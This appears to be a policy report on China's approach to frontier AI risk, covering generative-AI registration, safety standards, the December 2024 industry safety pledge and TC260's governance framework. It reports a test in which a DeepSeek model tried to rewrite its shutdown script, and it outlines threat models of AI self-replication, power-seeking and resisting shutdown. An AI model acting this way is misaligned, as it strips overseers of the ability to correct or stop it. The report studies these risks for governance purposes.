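# How China's government promotes awareness of frontier AI risks among its AI developers

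## Frontier AI risk and the Chinese bodies that deal with it

Frontier AI risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a model might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or people might lose the ability to steer it or shut it down. Several Chinese companies build models this capable. Since 2024, Chinese state bodies, together with research institutes and industry groups close to them, have issued safety commitments, risk frameworks, standards and tests that address these dangers. Most of these documents are not legally binding.

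The Chinese government also wants AI to grow quickly. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers*, concluded that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about AI safety, but that their immediate priority was innovation as a source of economic growth. This report examines how a government with that priority gets its developers to take catastrophic risks seriously, and with what result. The answer depends largely on who issued a given document and whether it is binding.

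### Four kinds of harm

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, developers agree on three areas of extreme risk: advanced cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems that act on their own in ways people did not intend. There is less agreement on a fourth, the manipulation of people, though Chinese researchers test for it.

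In the cyber case, a model might read the software that runs a power grid, find a flaw that nobody has noticed and write the code to exploit it. Skilled attackers can already do this by hand. A model might let unskilled attackers do it too, and several essential systems might fail at once.

The Forum's example of a weapons risk is a low-skilled group using a model to build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could make before. A model increases this danger to the extent that it helps more than existing tools do, so one that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little.

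A chatbot could manipulate a lonely user by winning their trust and then pushing them towards self-harm. SALAD-Bench, a safety test from Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers this kind of conduct. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do safety work, quotes the test's definition of it as exploiting someone's trust or pressuring them into things they don't want to do. One such conversation is tragic but not catastrophic, so the case for counting manipulation as a frontier risk rests on the fact that a single model can talk to millions of people.

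Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down an AI system. In late November 2026, the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in testing, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The rate was 40% without guardrails, the filters and monitors that a company places around a hosted model, and 12% with them. This is far less serious than a system that nobody can switch off, but a developer would want to know about it before release.

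These categories are not purely Western. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated the panel that advised on the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2026), although the panel gave only technical feedback and endorses no policy.

### Why open weights matter

A company can keep a model on its own servers and let people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Or it can release an open-weight model by publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. When a model runs only on the company's servers, the company can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with copies on other people's machines, and others can retrain those copies to get round the built-in safeguards. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* stresses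 that the release cannot be undone.

A recent example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled on July 17, 2026. Three days later, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Scientific American reported that the company still planned to release the model's full weights by July 27, which would let other organisations host and alter it.

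Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, and cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capability. Guardrails on a hosted service therefore cover only some uses of a leading Chinese model. For the rest, the decision to publish the weights is the last point at which the developer or a Chinese regulator has any control. In the DeepSeek result, the 40% figure is the relevant one for these uses, because someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the provider's filters.

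Chinese companies differ in how openly they release their models. ByteDance opens only some of its models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Technicians at Moonshot told the article's writer that their research team favoured openness, while the marketing team wanted the revenue of a closed product. The state has pushed towards openness since at least 2021, when it made open-source code a priority in its five-year plan. Beijing let DeepSeek, Moonshot and the makers of GLM publish the weights of their strong 2026 models, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials found the danger tolerable. But Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" of open-weight models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

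### One word for safety and security

English distinguishes safety, which concerns accidents and unintended behaviour, from security, which concerns attackers and, in politics, threats to the state. Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both, so English translations vary. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has "security" in the Chinese drafters' own English title. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "safety", reasoning that the text mostly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems. The newsletter ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* uses both, as "safety/security".

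Official English translations of *anquan* have changed too. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) points out that the official translation used "safety", where translations of some earlier documents had used "security". A Chinese call for AI *anquan* may therefore refer to a rogue model, a data leak or a chatbot that criticises the Party, and readers can tell which only from the risks the text lists.

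### Who does what

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a state body, is the main regulator of online content and public AI services. It decides which chatbots may open to the public and polices them afterwards. By July 2026, the first phase of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), also a state body, handles industrial policy for AI, which includes promoting the industry. It also makes rules. In April 2026, it and nine other institutions issued final measures on AI ethics review, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

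TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, drafts technical standards within the official standards system and issues the AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. The organisations that drafted the 2025 standard include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and DeepSeek, as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so some developers helped write the test that their own products face. TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair is the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and a vice-chair comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

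That academy (CAICT) is a research institute under MIIT. It has tested AI products as a third party since 2018, and companies probably take part because a good score helps them win customers. CAICT also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a group of private companies and academic institutions that published a set of safety commitments in December 2024. According to the survey *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, managing the alliance probably gives CAICT a good deal of influence over the industry.

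Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institution, builds models, supports the Chinese AI industry, and runs safety evaluations. Its director, Zhou Bowen, has spoken publicly about severe risks, including loss of control.

Concordia AI is the only organisation in this group outside the state. It studies frontier risks, advises on them and tests models. On the home page of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, it describes its risk monitoring platform as an effort to evaluate safety independently. But it works closely with the others. It collected examples of good industry practice with CAICT in 2024 and has published a risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory. Much of what English-language readers know about Chinese AI safety, including a fair amount of what follows here, comes from Concordia AI, which takes part in the work it reports on.

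No Chinese body is clearly in charge of frontier AI risk. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts eight ministries and other state bodies with a stake in it, including the army, plus newer technical networks. It finds that Beijing still lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI risk.

### The registration system

China had binding rules for AI before any of its frontier-risk documents existed. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey by 解, 任 and 周 (2026) for the law firm Han Kun, traces these rules from those on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, through those on synthetic media, which took effect in January 2023. The most important rules for chatbots, the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on August 15, 2023. The CAC, MIIT and five other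 bodies signed them.

Article 4 contains the main duties. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out prohibited content, such as incitement to overturn the socialist system. They must also work to prevent discrimination and respect intellectual property, privacy and other people's rights. Under Article 17, any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. Regulators may warn a provider that breaks the rules or order it to correct the fault. They can suspend the service in serious cases or if the provider refuses to comply.

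The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, so the measures do not apply to a powerful model kept inside a laboratory, even if it is dangerous. Article 2 does not mention the publication of model weights.

The process after a company files is harder to see. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise reconstructed it from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. A company usually starts with an ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. If the product faces the public, the company then goes through a second, much tougher filing. It submits documents including a self-assessment report, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, and creates accounts so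 that the provincial cyberspace office can test the model before launch. The company may have to fine-tune the model and resubmit several times before the CAC is satisfied. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, since it can adjust the model and try again. According to Concordia AI, both the provincial and the national authority must approve.

Scholars have disagreed about whether to call this a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model, which amounts to licensing. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan on public-facing products, though the lawyers contradicted one another on details and described procedures that kept changing.

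By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 generative AI services. A year later the total was 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest total, as of October 31, 2026, is 1,245, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications built on registered models had gone through a simpler local procedure. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders don't know how many companies gave up or are still waiting.

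### What the test measures

The 2025 standard explains how a developer should check its own model before filing. It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates socialist core values, from subversion to pornography, and nine concern discrimination. Five cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven cover harm to other people's rights, including health, reputation and privacy. The last two deal with inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

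The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it every month. It then tests the model on at least 1,000 of these questions with people checking the answers, and on at least 1,000 with automated tools checking them. At least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample from a separate bank of at least 500 questions that it ought to refuse. To guard against excessive caution, it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate questions about subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

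The minimum number of questions for each risk gives a good idea of the drafters' priorities. Each political or discrimination risk needs at least 50 questions, while each of the other risks needs only 20. That makes a minimum of 850 questions for the political and discrimination groups and 280 for the remaining three groups. The questions that a model should refuse need to cover only the political and discrimination groups.

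Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control do not appear among the 31 risks. A question about making a weapon might fall under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", so the test has some relevance to misuse. But it samples a model's answers to plain questions and does not measure what the model can do. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, notes that the draft version of the standard did not call for red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to trick the model into bad behaviour. It also reports that in a February 2024 technical document, TC260 told developers to pay attention to long-term dangers such as deception of humans, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but did not explain how. The draft national standard that followed three months later left out the reference to these dangers.

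The authorities' own tests before launch might go further, but they publish nothing about them. The insiders whom Bit Wise interviewed all expected content control to be the main focus. So the registration system matters for frontier risk mostly because it gives regulators access to public-facing models before launch and the power to hold them back. Regulators could use the same power to check for dangerous capabilities.

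### Law, standard, guidance and pledge

Chinese documents on AI risk vary greatly in how binding they are, and an English headline about China's "new AI rules" may refer to any of the four kinds below.

| Kind | Example | If a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Law, including binding rules from ministries and regulators | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Warning, order to correct, suspension of the service |
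| Standard | Basic safety requirements for generative AI, 2025 | No direct penalty, but trouble with registration |
| Official guidance | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in 2024 | No legal penalty |
| Voluntary pledge | AIIA's safety commitments, 2024 | No legal penalty; some risk to reputation |

The line between the first two is blurred. The 2025 standard is "recommended", so it is not legally binding, but its introduction states that it supports filing and registration, and registration is compulsory. 贾's *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* similarly describes the February 2024 technical document as not mandatory but an important reference for regulators judging a service. In practice, provincial offices often ask for more than the written minimum. NetEase, which sells compliance help, advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least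 97%, Bit Wise reports. A standard on frontier risks could become binding in the same indirect way if regulators tied it to registration.

China has no general AI law. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, spoke of speeding up work on one, according to Merits & Tree. The legislature has added a passage on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that the passage puts no new binding obligations on developers because it sits in a chapter about what the state will support and promote.

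Western companies took a different route by publishing their own policies, called frontier safety frameworks. Each sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies have followed, by the Frontier Model Forum's count. The frameworks centre on if-then rules. If tests show that a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm (Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology"), the company assesses the model more closely and adds safeguards. A second threshold determines whether the model, with those safeguards, is safe enough to release or train further. Companies have not yet settled on a baseline for measuring risk. A cautious company that uses a fixed baseline may fall behind less careful rivals. If it instead counts only the risk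 that its model adds to what is already available, each release can make the next one look acceptable, and the total risk gradually increases. This problem is especially difficult for open-weight models, because each one stays available permanently and becomes part of the baseline for the next.

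## The industry safety commitments of December 2024

On December 24, 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that CAICT drafted and issued through AIIA. Most of the country's leading AI developers signed, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) calls the pledge the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken. But most of its six commitments concern ordinary product safety. The parts on frontier risk are short and loosely worded, and no signatory promised to withhold a model for being too dangerous.

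### What the companies promised

In the English text (China AI Industry Alliance, 2024), the companies describe self-regulation as a way to support "high-quality development". They also accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" but do not name any specific overseer.

Under Commitment I, each company will put a leader in charge of AI safety, set up a specialised team to assess risks, and manage those risks throughout development and deployment. It will also define "realistic safety risk baselines" and take appropriate measures when it releases open-source models. This commitment could matter a good deal for frontier risk if companies use the baselines to rule out serious help with biological weapons, but the wording also allows baselines that cover only minor problems, such as wrong answers about train times.

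A safety team may also have limited influence. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, says that large companies usually make one business department responsible for AI safety, and that this department then has trouble coordinating the engineers, researchers and lawyers elsewhere in the group.

Under Commitment II, specialists red-team each model before its release or update. For large models, the companies prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These tests mostly check whether a product works reliably, such as whether a hospital's assistant recommends the right dose. Red-teamers could also check whether a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons, but the companies did not commit to this.

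Commitment III covers ordinary data security. Companies will look for data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples in the training material, and will encrypt the data their services handle. They will also stop models from revealing business secrets or users' files.

In Commitment IV, companies promise to monitor the hardware and software that their AI systems run on, stage mock break-ins and prepare a response to real incidents. This could reduce frontier risk by making dangerous models harder to steal, though the companies did not mention model weights. It does little for models that other people download. According to CAICT's 2026 report, when people ran DeepSeek's models on their own machines with a tool called Ollama, it left a network port open without any login, so outsiders could reach the model. DeepSeek could not have prevented this by fulfilling Commitment IV.

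Under Commitment V, companies will tell the public about their safety measures and each model's capabilities, suitable uses, limits and potential risks. They can do so in a model's documentation or a service agreement. A developer might publish detailed results from tests of dangerous capabilities or add a general warning to its terms of service.

Commitment VI comes closest to addressing loss of control. The companies promised to do and share research on the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and of embodied intelligence, which mostly means robots. The risks they list are bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". Bias is on the list because "frontier" here refers more to new applications than to very large-scale harm. The companies did not say what they would do if the findings were alarming.

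Biological and chemical weapons do not appear in any of the six commitments, and neither do cyberattacks carried out with a model's help.

### Who signed and who did not

Six of the first signatories belong to China's large technology groups: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of ByteDance, which did not sign under its own name. Four others are younger model developers: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The rest are the established AI companies iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, the state-owned operator China Mobile, and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. An English copy of the list gives DeepSeek's name as "DeepQuest", so a search for "DeepSeek" may miss the company.

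Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, is the most important company that did not sign. Shanghai AI Laboratory did not sign either, but it is a research institution and the pledge was for companies.

By January 2026 the number of signatories had risen to 22, according to CAICT's report. The report does not name them, so it does not show whether Moonshot was one of the five new signatories. A month later, China Daily covered an AI safety report that still referred to voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies.

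### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

Seven months before the Chinese pledge, 16 companies made a similar one at an international summit in Seoul, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024). OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company to do so at the time. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by February 7, 2025, along with Nvidia and the American company Magic (MLex, 2025). All three Chinese companies were also among the first signatories of the AIIA pledge.

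Singer found similar and sometimes identical wording in the two texts, and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one. The table compares the main promises.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | AI models in general, with some wording for large models |
| Risk assessment | Throughout the model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Risk management throughout development and deployment |
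| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" | Red-teaming before a release or update, with priority for general abilities and five sectors |
| Outside evaluators | Companies consider their results "as appropriate" | No promise |
| Risk thresholds | Levels at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Risk above the threshold | Set procedures, and no development or deployment if safeguards cannot lower the risk enough | General processes for reducing risk, and no promise to stop |
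| Responsibility | Clear roles and sufficient resources | A named leader and a specialised team |
| Transparency | A published safety framework, public reporting on its use, and more detail for governments | Public information about safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks |
| Model weights | Protection of unreleased weights | No promise about theft, but "appropriate" measures for open-source releases |
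| Users' data | No promise | Encryption and access controls |

The December 2024 commitments and the Seoul commitments are most alike on risk management, safety staff and public information about a model's limits. Both also include red-teaming, but only the Seoul text mentions severe threats, so Singer overstates the similarity when he writes that both groups of companies promised to use red-teaming to identify them. A Chinese signatory could keep its commitment by red-teaming a model only for rude or inaccurate answers.

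The largest difference is in thresholds. Under the Seoul text, a company decides in advance how much severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose that level, and gives examples of models that would exceed it. For example, a company might decide that none of its models may enable an untrained person to make a dangerous virus. If tests show that a new model comes close to doing so, the company adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. If that risk is still too high, it must not deploy the model. Seoul signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases. The UK government stressed at the time that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had accepted this condition.

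Each AIIA signatory sets a baseline, but the pledge does not link it to severe harm or release decisions. The company does not have to publish or explain the baseline.

The Seoul text is not especially strict either. Each company sets its own thresholds, which can be very high, and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It is supposed to consult "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, which for Zhipu means the Chinese government. It can also withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details. Still, a company that follows the text must write down in advance what would make it stop, and outsiders can compare this with what it does later.

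CAICT's researchers knew about the stopping rule when they drafted the Chinese pledge. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risk from the same month, notes that the Seoul companies promised to set risk thresholds and to pause development and deployment when the risk was too great. The report also advises companies to first consider postponing or cancelling deployment if a high-priority risk would seriously affect a particular use and they cannot reduce it soon. The pledge does not include this advice.

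Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had left lasting damage. This explanation fits Beijing's emphasis on growth, though CAICT itself has not given a reason.

Thresholds also pose a practical difficulty. CAICT's 2026 report points out that nobody can easily calculate the probability that someone will use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. But under the Seoul text, a company can define a threshold by what a model can do, which it can test without estimating how likely an attack is.

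The Chinese text is more detailed on data and infrastructure, and it is the only one of the two with a line on open-source releases. That line could have been very useful because many strong Chinese models have open weights, but it leaves each company to decide what counts as appropriate. The 2026 report acknowledges that simple provider-side safeguards are hard to apply to open-source models. The strongest measure for a dangerous open-weight model is not to publish the weights, and the pledge does not mention this option.

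### The disclosures of July 2025

CAICT asked the signatories to report by March 15, 2025 on how they were carrying out the December 2024 pledge, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. It pointed to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as examples, although the pledge had not required a frontier safety framework. Concordia AI took the follow-up as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation.

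In July 2025, 18 companies published information about their safety work on a CAICT website. The commitments had only 17 original signatories, so at least one later signatory must have taken part. The companies described 43 practices, which CAICT sorted under the six commitments. The practices included the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures.

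The companies described an average of about 2.4 practices each, for a pledge with six parts. CAICT calls these practices "typical", so the companies may well do more than they described. But the disclosures were more a collection of good examples than an account of how each company was meeting each promise.

The companies' disclosures suggest that Chinese companies have safety staff and procedures, and that at least some have set baselines. They are much weaker evidence about how the companies handle frontier risk. In its 2026 report, CAICT advises developers to draw up rules on compliance and on frontier risk. Its example for compliance is Alibaba, which has requirements on personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property. Its example for frontier risk is OpenAI, whose framework limits deployment according to a model's level of danger. The report's examples of tests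 for deceptive or hidden behaviour in models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and other Western groups. CAICT had by then collected disclosures from 18 Chinese companies, and if one of them had described a comparable rule for frontier risk, CAICT would have had good reason to use it.

Nobody appears to have checked the disclosures independently. CAICT's report treats verification as future work and suggests that sandbox trials and cooperation with third parties could help ensure that companies' statements are true. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied an American pledge and concluded that companies should disclose how they keep such promises, in a form that others can verify. The Chinese companies met the first part of this recommendation by disclosing how they keep theirs. The January 2026 report mentions no disclosures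 after July 2025, and there is no sign of another round later that year.

### Was there a second round?

On July 26, 2025, CAICT presented a revised text, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The members of CnAISDA, a network of Chinese research institutions, launched the framework under CAICT's leadership. Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's head and AIIA's secretary-general, announced it with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a state think tank on the information industry.

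AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) treats this as a second round of commitments and calls DeepSeek and some other key companies "conspicuously absent" from it. DeepSeek's absence would be worrying, since it had signed the first pledge only seven months earlier. A reply to the article instead describes the supposed second round as AIIA's plan for follow-up work, which companies had not signed because the tasks lay in the future. It adds that DeepSeek was among the companies that had just disclosed how they were keeping their original promises.

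CAICT's own announcement supports the reply on the main point, since it lists the institutions that launched the framework but no company that signed or declined to sign. CnAISDA's founding members were universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, so DeepSeek's absence did not set it apart from other companies. The January 2026 report gives the number of signatories for the 2024 pledge but not for the 2025 framework.

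The reply is less accurate about the document itself. The framework is a full set of seven commitments, written as a code of conduct. The plan for future work is a single sentence in the announcement, where CAICT says it will work with "signatory companies" on disclosures and testing. That phrase probably refers to the companies that signed in 2024, but a reader could easily think that companies had also signed the new text. CAICT's report gives the number of participating companies but does not name them, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the claim about DeepSeek's disclosure.

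DeepSeek's supposed absence therefore doesn't show whether it had lost interest in safety. In the revised text, the first five commitments stayed almost the same, and they still contained no thresholds and no promise to stop. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, public education and training in AI skills. In the sixth, the institutions added a promise to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent it in high-risk situations. This promise is closer to frontier risk than anything in the 2024 text, although they did not say which fields or situations it covers.

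The 2024 version of the sixth commitment included research on "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. The 2025 version drops this wording and does not mention agents. AI Frontiers describes the new text as placing slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, which is right for misuse, but the text is weaker than before on loss of control.

That same week, CAICT unveiled an Open-Source Safety Initiative for large models, separate from the pledge, with partners including Ant Group and the British Standards Institution, according to City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025).

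### What a voluntary pledge can achieve

CAICT argued for self-regulation in its 2024 report because laws take a long time to write, while AI changes quickly. It noted that language models and systems that handle images had made great advances in the previous couple of years, and that agents and robots were already following. In CAICT's view, an industry group can respond sooner than lawmakers and bring together the different companies that build, adapt and sell a system. It can also work across borders, which matters because a flaw in an open-source model can spread to many countries.

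CAICT moved quickly on the pledge, with signatures in December, a reporting deadline in March and public disclosures in July. But the text has not stayed up to date. CAICT itself had used agents as an example of a technology that outpaces the law, yet the pledge's only revision so far no longer mentions them.

The argument from industry support is stronger. Only one Chinese company signed the Seoul text at first, and only three had signed by February 2025, whereas AIIA obtained 17 signatures at once. Companies had good reasons to join, since MIIT backs both CAICT and AIIA, which Singer argues gives the pledge particular weight. The softer wording probably also made the pledge easier to sign, in which case CAICT gained signatories partly by leaving out the promise that would matter most in a dangerous case.

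Voluntary commitments can also lead to binding rules. Singer points out that AIIA groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drafted a joint industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, which became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2024 pledge could likewise become a basis for regulation, but regulators would have to add thresholds themselves because the pledge contains none.

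Critics usually object that nobody enforces the pledge. The text provides for no inspector and no procedure for removing a signatory. CAICT can ask for information, and companies may not want to disappoint an institute so close to a ministry. This pressure is real, but it works best on things CAICT can easily ask about, such as whether a company has a safety team.

The Seoul commitments are also voluntary, and AI Frontiers found in 2025 that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their promises. But companies were supposed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, so anyone could see which ones had not. A breach of the AIIA pledge would be much harder to show, because so much depends on words like "realistic" and "appropriate".

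Better enforcement would therefore solve only part of the problem. Suppose a signatory's red team finds that a new model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The company records the finding, mentions a risk of misuse in the documentation, trains the model to refuse such requests and publishes the weights. Others then remove the refusals. Even an inspector with full powers might struggle to identify which of the six commitments the company had broken.

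At least one signatory has since gone further than the pledge requires. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages.

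## The national AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0

The AI Safety Governance Framework is TC260's non-binding catalogue of AI risks, with advice on how to reduce them. It covers biological weapons and models that resist shutdown, neither of which the AIIA pledge mentions. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, and the passages on loss of control have become more concrete each time.

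All three versions of the framework sort risks into categories, match them with technical countermeasures, propose policies for government and industry, and give safety advice to the people who build and use AI. For example, version 2.0 lists the risk that terrorists will learn about weapons from a model. The matching countermeasure is to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training data.

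### Who writes the framework

TC260 organises the drafting, but many others contribute. It released version 2.0 with CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team, which is also under the CAC. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the acknowledgements included China's most influential technical institutes close to the government, as well as research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article for the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, also mentions leading enterprises among the contributors.

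The official notice for version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two contributors: the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's centre for data and technology support. The regulator's own staff therefore worked directly on the text. Research institutes and companies also took part, but the notice does not name them.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's support centre, said that China still lacked routine specialist testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

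Company engineers who help write the framework's passages on loss of control have to think about that risk, which is probably one of the more effective ways to raise awareness among developers. But taking part also gives companies a chance to soften passages that could later cost them money.

### How guidance becomes a requirement

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it. Sheehan and Singer report that some of these standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October. They compare the framework with the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards institute, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

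Risk grading has moved more slowly than labelling. Ten days after version 2.0 was released, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for risk grading. Concordia AI reports that grading AI applications was still among the 2026 priorities that TC260 published in April, alongside agent safety and guardrails. Labelling may have come first because it helps the state control information, which has long been its main concern with AI, but labels are also much easier to specify than levels of risk.

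Regulators can also use the framework without waiting for a standard. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the text is not compulsory but gives regulators a way to measure companies. In the interview, which 杭州网 published as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he added that companies that follow the framework should also earn more trust from users.

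For example, a test for models that hide their abilities could move from the framework into a recommended standard, and regulators could then come to expect it at registration, as they did with the 2025 standard on chatbot content.

TC260's new working group on AI safety could write such a test. At the group's first meeting, on March 31, 2026, its chair, Zhou Bowen, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI. He also suggested that countries might recognise each other's evaluation results. One vice-chair comes from CNCERT and another from a Ministry of Public Security research institute, so the group will probably focus at least as much on cybersecurity and crime as on models that act on their own.

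### Version 1.0: a danger for the future

TC260 released version 1.0 on September 9, 2024. The introduction presents the framework as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 proposal for international cooperation on AI. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reprinted the introduction in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).

Version 1.0 mostly covers flaws in AI systems and the risks of using them, but it also warns that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power. These abilities would be much more dangerous together. A system with more computing power could do more, and its copies on other machines would keep running if someone switched off the original. Influence over people or institutions could help it block further attempts to stop it.

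It was unusual for a Chinese standards body to put this in an official document. But the document described something that might happen one day, so a developer in 2024 could reasonably have decided that it did not yet apply to any of its products.

SESEC described version 1.0 as a "toolbox" that countries and organisations could adapt, and predicted that new Chinese standards would largely follow it. SESEC also expected lawmakers to refer to the framework as they worked on AI legislation.

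### Version 2.0: weapons, open models and risk grading

Version 2.0 came out on September 15, 2025. It kept the first version's structure but classified risks in more detail and added principles for grading them. TC260 also rewrote its safety advice to follow an AI system from development through use, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains.

The framework added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence to its discussion of loss of control. Developers tune their safeguards to models they have already tested, so if the next model is far more capable than expected, those safeguards may fail before developers can replace them.

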